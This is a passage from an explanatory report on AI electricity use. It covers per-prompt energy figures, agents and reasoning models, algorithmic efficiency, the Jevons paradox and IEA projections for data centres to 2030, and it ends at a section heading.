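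OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't explain how OpenAI calculated the figure or what it included. A team at Microsoft Research separately estimated a median of 0.34 watt-hours for models with more than 200 billion parameters, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*.

These figures agree more closely than one would expect from such different methods. Elsworth and colleagues note that published results for Llama 3.1 70B alone range from about 0.28 to 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. In 2022 researchers measured BLOOM at about 4 watt-hours per prompt over 18 days of real use, but they ran it without batching.

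### What Google counted

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours, for May 2025, is the best documented of these because the company measured its own machines while they served the public. Its team listed every model behind the Gemini assistant, including small ones that only sort prompts or rank answers, and identified the machines that ran them. They measured the electricity at each machine's power supply, multiplied it by the site's PUE, and divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

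| Part of the total | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 0.02 | 8% |

Across all of Google's data centres, the chips alone used an average of 0.14 watt-hours per prompt, and the total is about 1.7 times that. Google's narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours counts only the chips in the tenth of its data centres that use the least energy per prompt.

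Google reports that the median energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which multiply to about 32. The median a year earlier must have been about 8 watt-hours, more than twice de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT. His estimate may have been too high for ChatGPT, but it was not unreasonable for an AI assistant of that time.

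### What the median can hide

Google chose the median because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest and would raise the average well above what a typical prompt uses. These prompts are either very long or go to a model that few people use. The median is a good measure of how much energy one ordinary message uses, but it is less useful for judging how quickly the whole service is becoming more efficient.

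To find the median, Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts in that order to the halfway point. The published figure is the average for the model that served that middle prompt, not the median of individual prompts. It can therefore change suddenly when users move from one model to another.

Suppose an assistant has a small model that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that uses 8. If the small model serves 45% of prompts, the median energy per prompt is 8 watt-hours. If the small model's share rises to 55%, the median falls 40-fold, to 0.2, even though neither model has become more efficient. The average falls only 17%, from 4.5 to 3.7 watt-hours.

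These numbers are invented, and much of Google's improvement was surely real. The paper describes better batching, shorter number formats and models that activate only a small part of their parameters. But it also attributes part of the improvement to smaller models such as Gemini Flash, which Google trains to imitate larger ones, so some of the 33-fold fall may have come from a switch of this kind. Google has not published the average alongside the median, which would show how much.

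The figure also covers only text prompts. According to the IEA, generating a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text answer.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, often generating many more tokens than the user sees. An agent works through a task in a series of turns, each with a new call to the model. It might read some files, run a program, look at the result and decide what to do next.

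The IEA's 2026 report gives these estimates for the electricity used by the GPUs alone:

| Request | GPU energy (watt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Text answer, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 |
| Text answer, 235-billion-parameter model | 0.31 |
| Agent task, 70-billion-parameter model | 1.14 |
| Text answer with reasoning, 70-billion-parameter model | 7.6 |
| Agent task with reasoning, 70-billion-parameter model | 50 |

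The IEA calls these figures indicative. The values for text answers come from a public benchmark, the AI Energy Score. The agency did not measure a working agent, but estimated the agent figures from the tokens an agent might use in four to six calls to the model.

The figures could be too low or too high. In the tests in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, GPUs used 55 to 59% of the system's power. At that ratio, an agent task that used 50 watt-hours in the GPUs would use 85 to 91 watt-hours in all, not counting cooling. The AI Energy Score benchmark, however, runs one prompt at a time, and a company that batches its users' requests could cut the energy per prompt several-fold.

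The effect of reasoning on energy use also varies greatly by task. In the IEA's table, turning reasoning on increases the energy of a text answer about 150-fold. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that a thinking mode produced only 21 to 75% more tokens per problem, with less than 1% difference in the energy per token. Its test problems were probably hard enough that the model wrote out a lot of working even with the thinking mode off. Reasoning can lengthen a response by a much larger factor when the question is simple enough to answer in a few words.

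Agents use more energy partly because they reread their earlier work on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens of files, results and notes, the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn and 40,000 on the twentieth. Over the whole task it reads 420,000 tokens, although the record contains only 40,000. A KV cache saves much of this computation, but the chips must still store and read the cache. DoiT, a company that sells cloud services, cites a preprint by Bai and colleagues in which agents used up to 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as a chat about code, mostly to read input. Token use varied up to 30-fold between runs.

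Agents also leave GPUs idle while they wait for other programs to finish. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that an agent working through tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded chat service. A commercial operator would fill most of that idle time with other customers' work, so the difference should be much smaller in normal use.

Some of the electricity an agent uses powers hardware other than GPUs. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that agents also use ordinary processors, databases, storage and networks, so forecasters can't count only GPUs. Amazon told investors that agents were causing very large demand for ordinary processors.

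*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review from November, says the energy use of agents "remains largely unexplored". It suggests measuring energy per successful task instead of per token. An agent that uses 50 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds half the time uses 100 watt-hours per success. A model that uses more energy per attempt but rarely fails could use less per success.

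### How heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents

In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This is nearly 46 hours a day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once. The running time had risen elevenfold.

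In mid-August the median had been just over $600 a day, according to Fortune (2026). A fourfold rise by October fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Efficiency can't keep up with growth that fast for long. OpenAI's first chip for running models, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt of rated power as the commercial systems in its tests, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. If use doubles every month, it would cancel that gain in less than a month.

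OpenAI did not publish how much electricity was behind the $2,400, but a rough guess is possible. Epoch AI's capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt is $7.6 billion a year when spread over five years. A gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $0.6 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 7% of the combined capital and electricity cost. OpenAI's prices also have to cover research, staff and any profit, so electricity might be 1 to 4% of the price.

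On that assumption, the median researcher's agents would use between 340 and 1,400 kilowatt-hours a day. This equals the daily use of 12 to 47 American homes, or between a twelfth and a third of what ENIAC would use if it ran all day. It also equals the energy used by 1.4 to 5.7 million median Gemini prompts.

Few people use agents this heavily. OpenAI's researchers have unusually free access to its models, and it would cost $876 billion a year at list prices for a million people to use agents at the same rate every day. But agent use is growing outside OpenAI too. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

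### Ten billion prompts a day

Ordinary chat can account for only a small part of the electricity that AI uses. The IEA assumes 10 billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide and four times the 2.5 billion daily prompts that ChatGPT reported in mid-2025. It allows a generous average of 1 watt-hour per query, to include some heavier requests:

**10 billion queries × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh a year**

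This is less than 1% of the 485 TWh used by all data centres in 2025, and about 2% of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused ones. At OpenAI's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per prompt, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts would have needed an average of 35 megawatts. Over a year that is 0.31 TWh, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 once.

The result depends heavily on the average energy per query. If a tenth of the 10 billion daily queries were agent tasks at 50 watt-hours each, those tasks alone would use 18 TWh a year. Using the full 155 TWh would take about 8.5 billion such tasks a day, roughly one for every person on Earth.

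Agents are unlikely to explain most of the gap in 2025, because OpenAI only released Codex in April of that year and most of the growth in its use came later. Training and experiments must account for some of the rest. The earlier estimate for a company with a training run like Grok 4's was 1.2 TWh a year for research. If ten companies each used that much, they would add 12 TWh. Together with the 3.6 TWh for chat, this is only about a tenth of the 155 TWh.

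The IEA lists other possibilities, including image and video generation and business uses that don't appear in public statistics. It notes that AI is spreading through search, recommendations and customer support, where a model may run without anyone typing a prompt. Idle capacity could also be part of the answer, since a company may reserve far more machines for a new product than its early users need. Research budgets may be larger than the rough allowance here.

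Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each of these contributes. The IEA says no company that has published a per-query figure has said how it will divide its planned capacity between training, chat, video, agents and other work. These companies also haven't said how they expect the energy per query to change as reasoning and agents become normal.

### The same energy on ENIAC

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt is equal to 864 joules. One addition on ENIAC used about 35 joules, so the same electricity would have run ENIAC for five thousandths of a second, long enough to add about 25 ten-digit numbers.

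| Request | Energy (watt-hours) | Running time on ENIAC | Additions on ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt, 2025 | 0.24 | 0.005 seconds | 25 |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 | 0.007 seconds | 35 |
| ChatGPT query, de Vries's 2023 estimate | 3 | 0.06 seconds | 310 |
| Agent task with reasoning, IEA (GPUs only) | 50 | 1 second | 5,200 |

Each number in the last column would be ten times higher at ENIAC's original peak of 50,000 additions a second. The energy used by a Gemini prompt would have powered ENIAC for only one multiplication.

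These figures leave out the energy ENIAC used to read its input. Reading one punched card took about 24 watt-hours, 100 times as much as Gemini uses to answer a typical question.

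## Algorithmic progress and whether efficiency lowers total energy use

Google credits better models with most of the 33-fold fall in the energy used by a median Gemini prompt. These models need fewer operations per answer, but total electricity use falls only if companies don't use the freed computing capacity for something else.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure this kind of progress by fixing a level of performance and counting the operations each new method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the score of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network whose five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of test images. They retrained later networks from published code and noted when each matched that score. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer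 operations than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did half as much arithmetic on each pass. The computation needed had halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

The measured gain depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how fast a network adjusts its parameters, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.

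Retraining hundreds of language models would cost too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. (Ho and Besiroglu also worked on the estimate of how efficient conventional chips can become.) The team collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

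**loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>**

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more text lowers the loss, with diminishing returns. The team assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if *N* and *D* were larger by a fixed percentage each year. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the two percentages together give the yearly saving in computation.

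By this method, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. Over ten years, the central estimate compounds to a gain of about 20,000-fold, with a range from about 340-fold to about 100 million-fold. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The IEA quotes the eight-month figure without its range.

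The method also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled, which they aren't. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate far too high, and Ho takes the criticism seriously in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the field for Epoch AI.

### Savings that exist only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the steady stream of small inventions that a constant yearly rate suggests, and mostly didn't find it. They trained small language models and swapped one component at a time for an older version. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the computation. The combined gain over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate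 gains.

Much of the missing progress seems to come from changes that save more in larger training runs. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can compare many tokens at once. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The team extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, its figure for a notable 2023 model.

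| Change | Reduction in computation at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else the team counted | 2.6-fold |
| **Total** | **About 3,360-fold** |

The second row concerns how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra computation to add parameters. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that parameters and text should grow together. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 37.

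The comparison with an LSTM is misleading as a measure of energy savings, because no one would have trained an LSTM that large, so no company saved 352-fold by switching to transformers. For very small training runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose only about 20-fold over the whole decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law. The choice of baseline can even determine whether any progress appears. A series of increasingly large models that activate only some of their parameters for each token appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

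These results depend on a large extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> operations, five orders of magnitude short of the scale in the table, so a small error in the slope of either curve would change the figure of 352 a lot. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team estimated is 6.5 times the total here. Better data and other changes that the experiments did not cover could account for the difference.

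### Newer estimates

Most estimates that include recent models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models that never took the same test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the resulting gain in training efficiency as about sixfold a year. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. For each level of ability, it tracks the model that used the least training compute to get there, and its estimate depends on subjective weights for the different levels. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

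Ho thinks much of this progress comes from better training data, not better algorithms. Developers filter their text more carefully and often train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT and needed 3% of the training computation. But the 3% leaves out the training of BERT. Training both models saves no energy over training BERT alone, though DistilBERT uses less energy each time it runs. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds data and model size fixed and finds an efficiency gain of only about 1.6-fold a year.

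The best evidence of algorithmic progress in running models comes from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To separate better algorithms from falling profit margins, they looked at models that anyone can download and host, where competition keeps prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic improvement of about threefold a year.

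That threefold gain applies to the best-value models. Across all the downloadable models on a test of science questions, the adjusted factor was 0.85, with a 90% interval from 0.43 to 1.7, so there was no clear gain. Gundlach's team also compares its result with an experiment that measured a 3.1-fold improvement in energy efficiency, excluding hardware gains, but this was from 2023 to 2025, or only about 1.8-fold a year. Directly measured energy efficiency may be improving more slowly than prices suggest.

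| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training language models, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running the best-value models, 2024–2025 | 3-fold |
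| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training, many tests combined | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Training, including data and later stages | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to catch up with each level | 60-fold |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools several of the slower estimates and finds that the rates for training and running models agree. The low end of its range is 1.9-fold a year. A two- to threefold yearly reduction in the energy used for a fixed task seems a reasonable estimate. The faster estimates describe how soon a cheap model can match an expensive one, which partly depends on someone having trained the expensive one.

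Fewer operations also don't always mean proportionally less energy. A model that activates a tenth of its parameters for each token does a tenth of the arithmetic, but the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory. By contrast, a technique called FlashAttention saves time and energy by moving less data, without changing the number of operations, so these estimates don't include its savings.

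### The matrix multiplication proof

Language models spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, so a faster method could in principle save energy wherever they run. The ordinary method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

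This result is about asymptotic cost, which is how the number of operations grows as the matrices become arbitrarily large, ignoring constant multipliers. At *n* = 16,384, a realistic size for a large model, *n*<sup>3</sup> is about 1,450 times *n*<sup>9/4</sup>, so the new method saves nothing if its constant is 1,450 times that of the ordinary method. Nobody appears to have shown a practical saving yet. To write one token for one user, a model multiplies each matrix by a single column of numbers, which takes only *n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications anyway.

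### Where the savings went

Developers put most of the savings from better training methods into larger training runs. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold efficiency gain came as the computation used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Ho's team compares its 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023 with about a million-fold growth in computation.

More recent data show the same pattern. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5. Over the same period, the computation used for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold by their figures, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

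The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Five thousand times that is 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup>. Even a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be a 120-fold increase, which is 16 times the shared gain in efficiency.

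Companies could have used less computation. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest score needed 50 times less computation than at the start. Mertens and colleagues attribute this to shared progress and to each company's private methods. Companies do release such small models, which answer many ordinary prompts, but they also kept training larger ones.

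The safety report estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Dividing that by the yearly gain in chips' energy efficiency, about 1.4-fold, gives 3.6-fold yearly growth in energy use, a little faster than the yearly tripling between GPT-3 and Grok 4. This calculation leaves out algorithmic progress because developers used it to make better models instead of to reduce electricity use.

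Running the best models also became more expensive, even as the price of any fixed score fell. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the record-holding model on three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and write out more reasoning. These estimates use only five to seven record-holders per test. The average cost of running the software test across all models stayed roughly constant, as it would if people had a fixed budget and bought more computation as it became cheaper.

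### When a saving raises total use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. A simple model shows when the same would happen with computing. Suppose electricity is the only cost of a task, and efficiency, in tasks per kilowatt-hour, rises by a factor of *f*.

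1. The cost of a task falls to 1/*f* of what it was.
2. People respond by doing more tasks. Economists measure the response by the elasticity, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in cost. If *e* is constant, use rises by a factor of *f*<sup>e</sup>.
3. Each task needs 1/*f* of the energy, so total energy changes by *f*<sup>e</sup> × 1/*f*:

**change in total energy = *f*<sup>e−1</sup>**

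Total energy rises only if *e* is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the extra use cancels the whole saving.

Suppose efficiency doubles. If *e* is 0.5, use rises by 41% and total energy falls by 29%. Energy would have fallen by 50% if use had not changed, so the rebound effect cancels about two-fifths of the saving. If *e* is 1.5, use rises to 2.8 times its original level and total energy rises by 41%. The rebound is then 183% of the expected saving, an example of the Jevons paradox.

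This model's largest error is its assumption about cost. Electricity accounts for only about 7% of the combined cost of building and powering an AI data centre. If engineers halve the electricity a task needs and change nothing else, the task becomes 3.5% cheaper. Even with *e* at 1.5, use would rise by just 5.5%, and total energy would fall by 47%. A small gain of this kind would raise total energy use only if *e* exceeded 14. Better cooling is therefore very unlikely to raise total energy use by making computing cheaper.

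A better algorithm is different because it saves chip time as well as electricity. If a model needs half as many operations per answer, the same building can produce twice as many answers, and the cost of each falls by nearly half. The simple formula then works fairly well. A new chip falls in between, depending on its price. So the savings that reduce costs the most are the most likely to cause a large rebound.

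The model leaves out several other things:

- **New abilities.** People use AI more when it can do more, even if the price stays the same.
- **Saturation.** Elasticity can fall as people run out of uses for a service.
- **Free services.** Someone who pays nothing for a chatbot doesn't respond to its cost, although the company may respond by raising usage limits.
- **Shortages.** A company that can't get more power will fill its existing connection however efficient its chips become. Its energy use stays the same, so the rebound is 100% regardless of *e*.

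### The dispute over the Jevons paradox

In its 2026 report, the IEA writes that efficiency makes AI tools cheaper and more capable, which brings in more users, and it calls this the Jevons paradox. This is a rebound effect, which becomes the Jevons paradox only if the extra use more than cancels the energy saved. The IEA does not show that this has happened. Its other reasons for expecting growth, such as agents and video, would apply even if efficiency did not improve.

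Koomey calls the paradox "fallacious" on his blog. In an article explaining why, he and Masanet write that demand for AI is outpacing efficiency because the technology is new and expanding quickly, not because it has become more efficient. They object mainly to the idea that efficiency inevitably raises energy use. But they also describe what amounts to a rebound, possibly a large one, when they write that AI researchers often put efficiency gains into training even bigger models, "thus increasing electricity use".

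Wiesner and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a reasoning model can immediately turn any saving into a longer chain of thought, without new customers. They expect even a tenfold efficiency gain in hardware and a thousandfold gain in software to go into deeper reasoning and wider use. But reinvesting savings immediately does not raise total energy use unless the budget for reasoning also grows. If a company keeps that budget fixed and buys twice as much reasoning when the cost halves, *e* is exactly 1 and its energy use stays level.

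Data centres' nearly flat electricity use from 2010 to 2018 is evidence against the paradox being inevitable. Computing per kilowatt-hour rose about sixfold over that period, while electricity use rose by 6%. Even if efficiency caused all of the growth in computing, *e* was only 1.03. Some of the growth would surely have happened anyway, as people bought smartphones and companies moved their work online, so the true value was probably below 1. If so, efficiency lowered energy use compared with what it would otherwise have been, although the total did not fall.

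The growth since 2017 fits Koomey and Masanet's explanation better than a simple Jevons account. If *e* had stayed at 1.03, efficiency would have had to improve more than 50-fold every year for electricity use to grow by 13% a year after 2018. Either the elasticity or the demand independent of cost must therefore have changed. Wiesner's team would say the elasticity changed, since reasoning has no natural limit. That may be true of the most recent growth, but electricity use had already been rising quickly for seven years when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

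### Demand that would have come anyway

None of the participants puts a number on *e* for AI, but the growth in 2025 gives a rough ceiling. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% that year, according to the IEA. Suppose that algorithms improved threefold and chips 1.4-fold, so that efficiency rose 4.2-fold. The growth in energy then has two parts:

**1.5 = independent growth × 4.2<sup>e−1</sup>**

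Independent growth is how much demand would have risen with no change in efficiency. Choosing a value for *e* fixes the other term.

| Elasticity | Growth with no efficiency gain | Effect of the gain on 2025 electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1-fold | 51% lower |
| 0.8 | 2.0-fold | 25% lower |
| 1.0 | 1.5-fold | None |
| 1.28 | None | 50% higher |

If *e* were above 1.28, demand for AI would have shrunk in 2025 without the efficiency gains, which is very hard to believe. This ceiling on *e* depends on the assumed gain. It would be 1.18 or lower if energy per task falls at least tenfold a year, as the IEA claims, and 1.44 if the gain were 2.5-fold. Shortages of chips and power also limited growth in 2025, so people may have wanted more than 50% extra, and the real ceiling could be higher.

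Independent growth was probably large, judging by spending. The IEA reports that the main providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. In the simple model, cheaper tasks alone could raise revenue fivefold only if *e* were about 2.1, well above the ceiling. People were probably paying more because the models had become more useful. Investment has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

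For AI, *e* is probably near 1, and new demand probably explains most of the recent growth. If so, stopping work on efficiency would not have saved much electricity and might have used much more. But these figures can't rule out a modest Jevons effect, particularly from better algorithms, which lower nearly every cost at once.

Wiesner's team proposes limiting the rebound with caps on energy use or with taxes. A cap works whatever the elasticity is. A tax on electricity would have to be very large, because electricity is a small part of the cost of an answer. If a better algorithm halved that cost, the price of electricity would have to rise about fifteenfold to bring it back to its earlier level.

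Over eighty years, the effects of new technology on energy use become much harder to separate from those of efficiency. At ENIAC's efficiency, one 500-token reply would take nearly a terawatt-hour, so today's chatbot use would be impossible. Past efficiency gains made language models possible, and in that sense caused all of their electricity use. This does not mean that next year's gain will raise consumption. The first affordable transistor computers opened up many uses that tube machines could never have served, whereas a chatbot that becomes 40% more efficient has the same uses as before, and its users may not want 40% more answers.

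## Projecting AI energy use to 2030 and beyond

Most of the recent growth in AI's electricity use comes from new demand, so forecasting that use mostly means forecasting how much computing people will pay for. Forecasters start from things they can measure, such as past growth, server orders, planned data centers or chatbot prompts.

### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to assume that past growth will continue. Data centres' electricity use has grown by about 12% a year since 2017. At that rate, it would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 855 TWh in 2030. At 2025's growth rate of 17%, it would reach 1,060 TWh in 2030. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If that rate continued for ten years, they would use about 8,900 TWh in 2035, nearly a third of the 28,600 TWh that the whole world used in 2025, according to the IEA (2026).

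A projection of data center electricity use depends almost entirely on which growth rate the forecaster picks, and forecasters can't tell from a trend alone when it will end. Extending the growth of 2000 to 2005 would have produced a forecast of about 1,100 TWh for 2018, more than five times the actual figure. A forecast for 2025 based on the flat years from 2010 to 2018 would have been about 215 TWh, less than half of actual use.

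### Counting servers

The IEA uses a method that Berkeley Lab developed over two decades, which starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship:

1. Add up the servers shipped in recent years and subtract those old enough for their owners to have retired them.
2. Estimate the average power of each type of server.
3. Add disks and the network equipment inside the building.
4. Multiply by the PUE for each type of data centre and region.

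The second step uses this formula:

**average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power**

A server that draws 8 kilowatts at most and 2 when idle, with a utilisation of 60%, averages 5.6 kilowatts.

This is the best method for the next few years, because data centres can't use electricity without equipment, and manufacturers know their orders and factory plans well in advance. But the shipment forecasts come from market research firms and cover only about five years. They can also be badly wrong within that time, as when IDC overestimated the number of American servers in 2010 by a third. The IEA also applies American estimates of servers' lifetimes, power and utilisation to the whole world.

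### Adding up announced projects

According to the IEA, building every commercial data centre planned at the start of 2026 would at least double the sector's capacity. Companies won't build them all, and some lists of projects far exceed any plausible demand.

Texas has one of the longest queues for connecting large new loads to the grid. In December 2024, ERCOT, which operates the state's main grid, had applications for about 63 gigawatts, around three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue had reached 130 gigawatts by April 2025 and more than 230 by January 2026. ERCOT's customers have never used more than 85 gigawatts at once. If data centres still made up three-quarters of the queue, they would account for about 170 gigawatts, while the IEA expects the entire United States to have 100 gigawatts of data centres in 2030.

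Connection queues overstate demand. Developers may apply in several places for a data centre they will build only once, and they tend to request all the power a site might eventually need. In many places a connection takes five to ten years, so developers have reason to apply before they have customers or money, and more reason as the queue grows. For example, a developer might apply for 1 gigawatt in each of three places, build one data centre and use 48% of its capacity on average, the IEA's figure for the world. The queue would show 3 gigawatts, but average demand would be 0.48 gigawatts. The grid must still be able to supply the data centre's peak demand, so the queue exaggerates the need for power stations less than it exaggerates energy use.

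Power companies also add to the backlog. ERCOT's queue for new generation has 225 gigawatts of wind and solar projects alone. Some grid operators have begun to require larger upfront payments and to give priority to projects that are ready to connect.

A list of projects can also be too short, because developers have not yet announced most of the data centres that will open in the mid-2030s.

### Multiplying tasks by energy per task

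This method works for a well-defined service such as text chat, but chat accounts for little of AI's electricity use. The IEA's figure of 10 billion queries a day corresponds to less than 4 TWh a year, out of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres. Most of the rest goes to work that nobody outside the companies can count.

This method also requires estimates of the number of tasks and the energy per task, each of which changes several-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, energy per task falls about 1,300-fold in five years. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, it falls about 170-fold, and the forecast of total energy use for the same number of tasks is 7.6 times as high.

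### The IEA's outlook

In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh to 945 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centres account for two-thirds of the increase, with their use rising from 155 to about 465 TWh, while use by all other data centres rises from 330 to 480 TWh. The United States and China together account for nearly four-fifths of the growth.

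For AI-focused data centres, this works out to growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA expects annual accelerator shipments in 2030 to be only 2.2 times those in 2025, in line with the industry's forecasts.

Three other cases change the assumptions:

| Case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 1,637 | Faster adoption of AI, and suppliers gradually overcome shortages |
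| Base | 945 | 1,193 | Strong demand, held back by shortages in the near term |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 1,013 | Same demand as Base, but with smaller and more efficient models |
| Headwinds | 833 | 942 | Slower adoption, disappointing profits and local delays |

In 2030, the highest case is only 21% above the lowest, whereas the IEA and S&P differ by more than 60% on how much electricity data centres used in 2025. Cryptocurrency mining explains much but not all of that difference. The range of cases therefore reflects different assumptions about the future within one model, and the true uncertainty must be larger.

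The High Efficiency Case also assumes only modest efficiency gains. In 2035, data centres use 180 TWh less than in the Base Case, and about 70 TWh of this comes from a lower PUE (1.13 instead of 1.21). The computing equipment itself uses only 9% less electricity. The yearly gains that researchers have measured from better algorithms are many times larger, though companies have mostly used them to do more computing. The case also assumes that more AI runs outside data centres, for example on people's own devices, which moves some electricity use out of the total without necessarily saving it.

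The IEA has already lowered its highest case for 2030, the Lift-Off Case, but has barely changed its Base Case. Its 2025 report projected that data centres' electricity use would triple in the Lift-Off Case, from 415 TWh in 2024 to roughly 1,250 TWh in 2030. The new figure is about a fifth lower because the shortages of chips and power equipment got worse.

In November 2026 the IEA published its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts the new projection for data centres at roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario, which counts firmly developed government policies even if they are not yet in force. That could be the old 945 TWh rounded up or an upward revision of at most about 6%. Evans (2026), reviewing the outlook for Carbon Brief, says its main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite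 the energy crisis that followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

### Estimates for the United States

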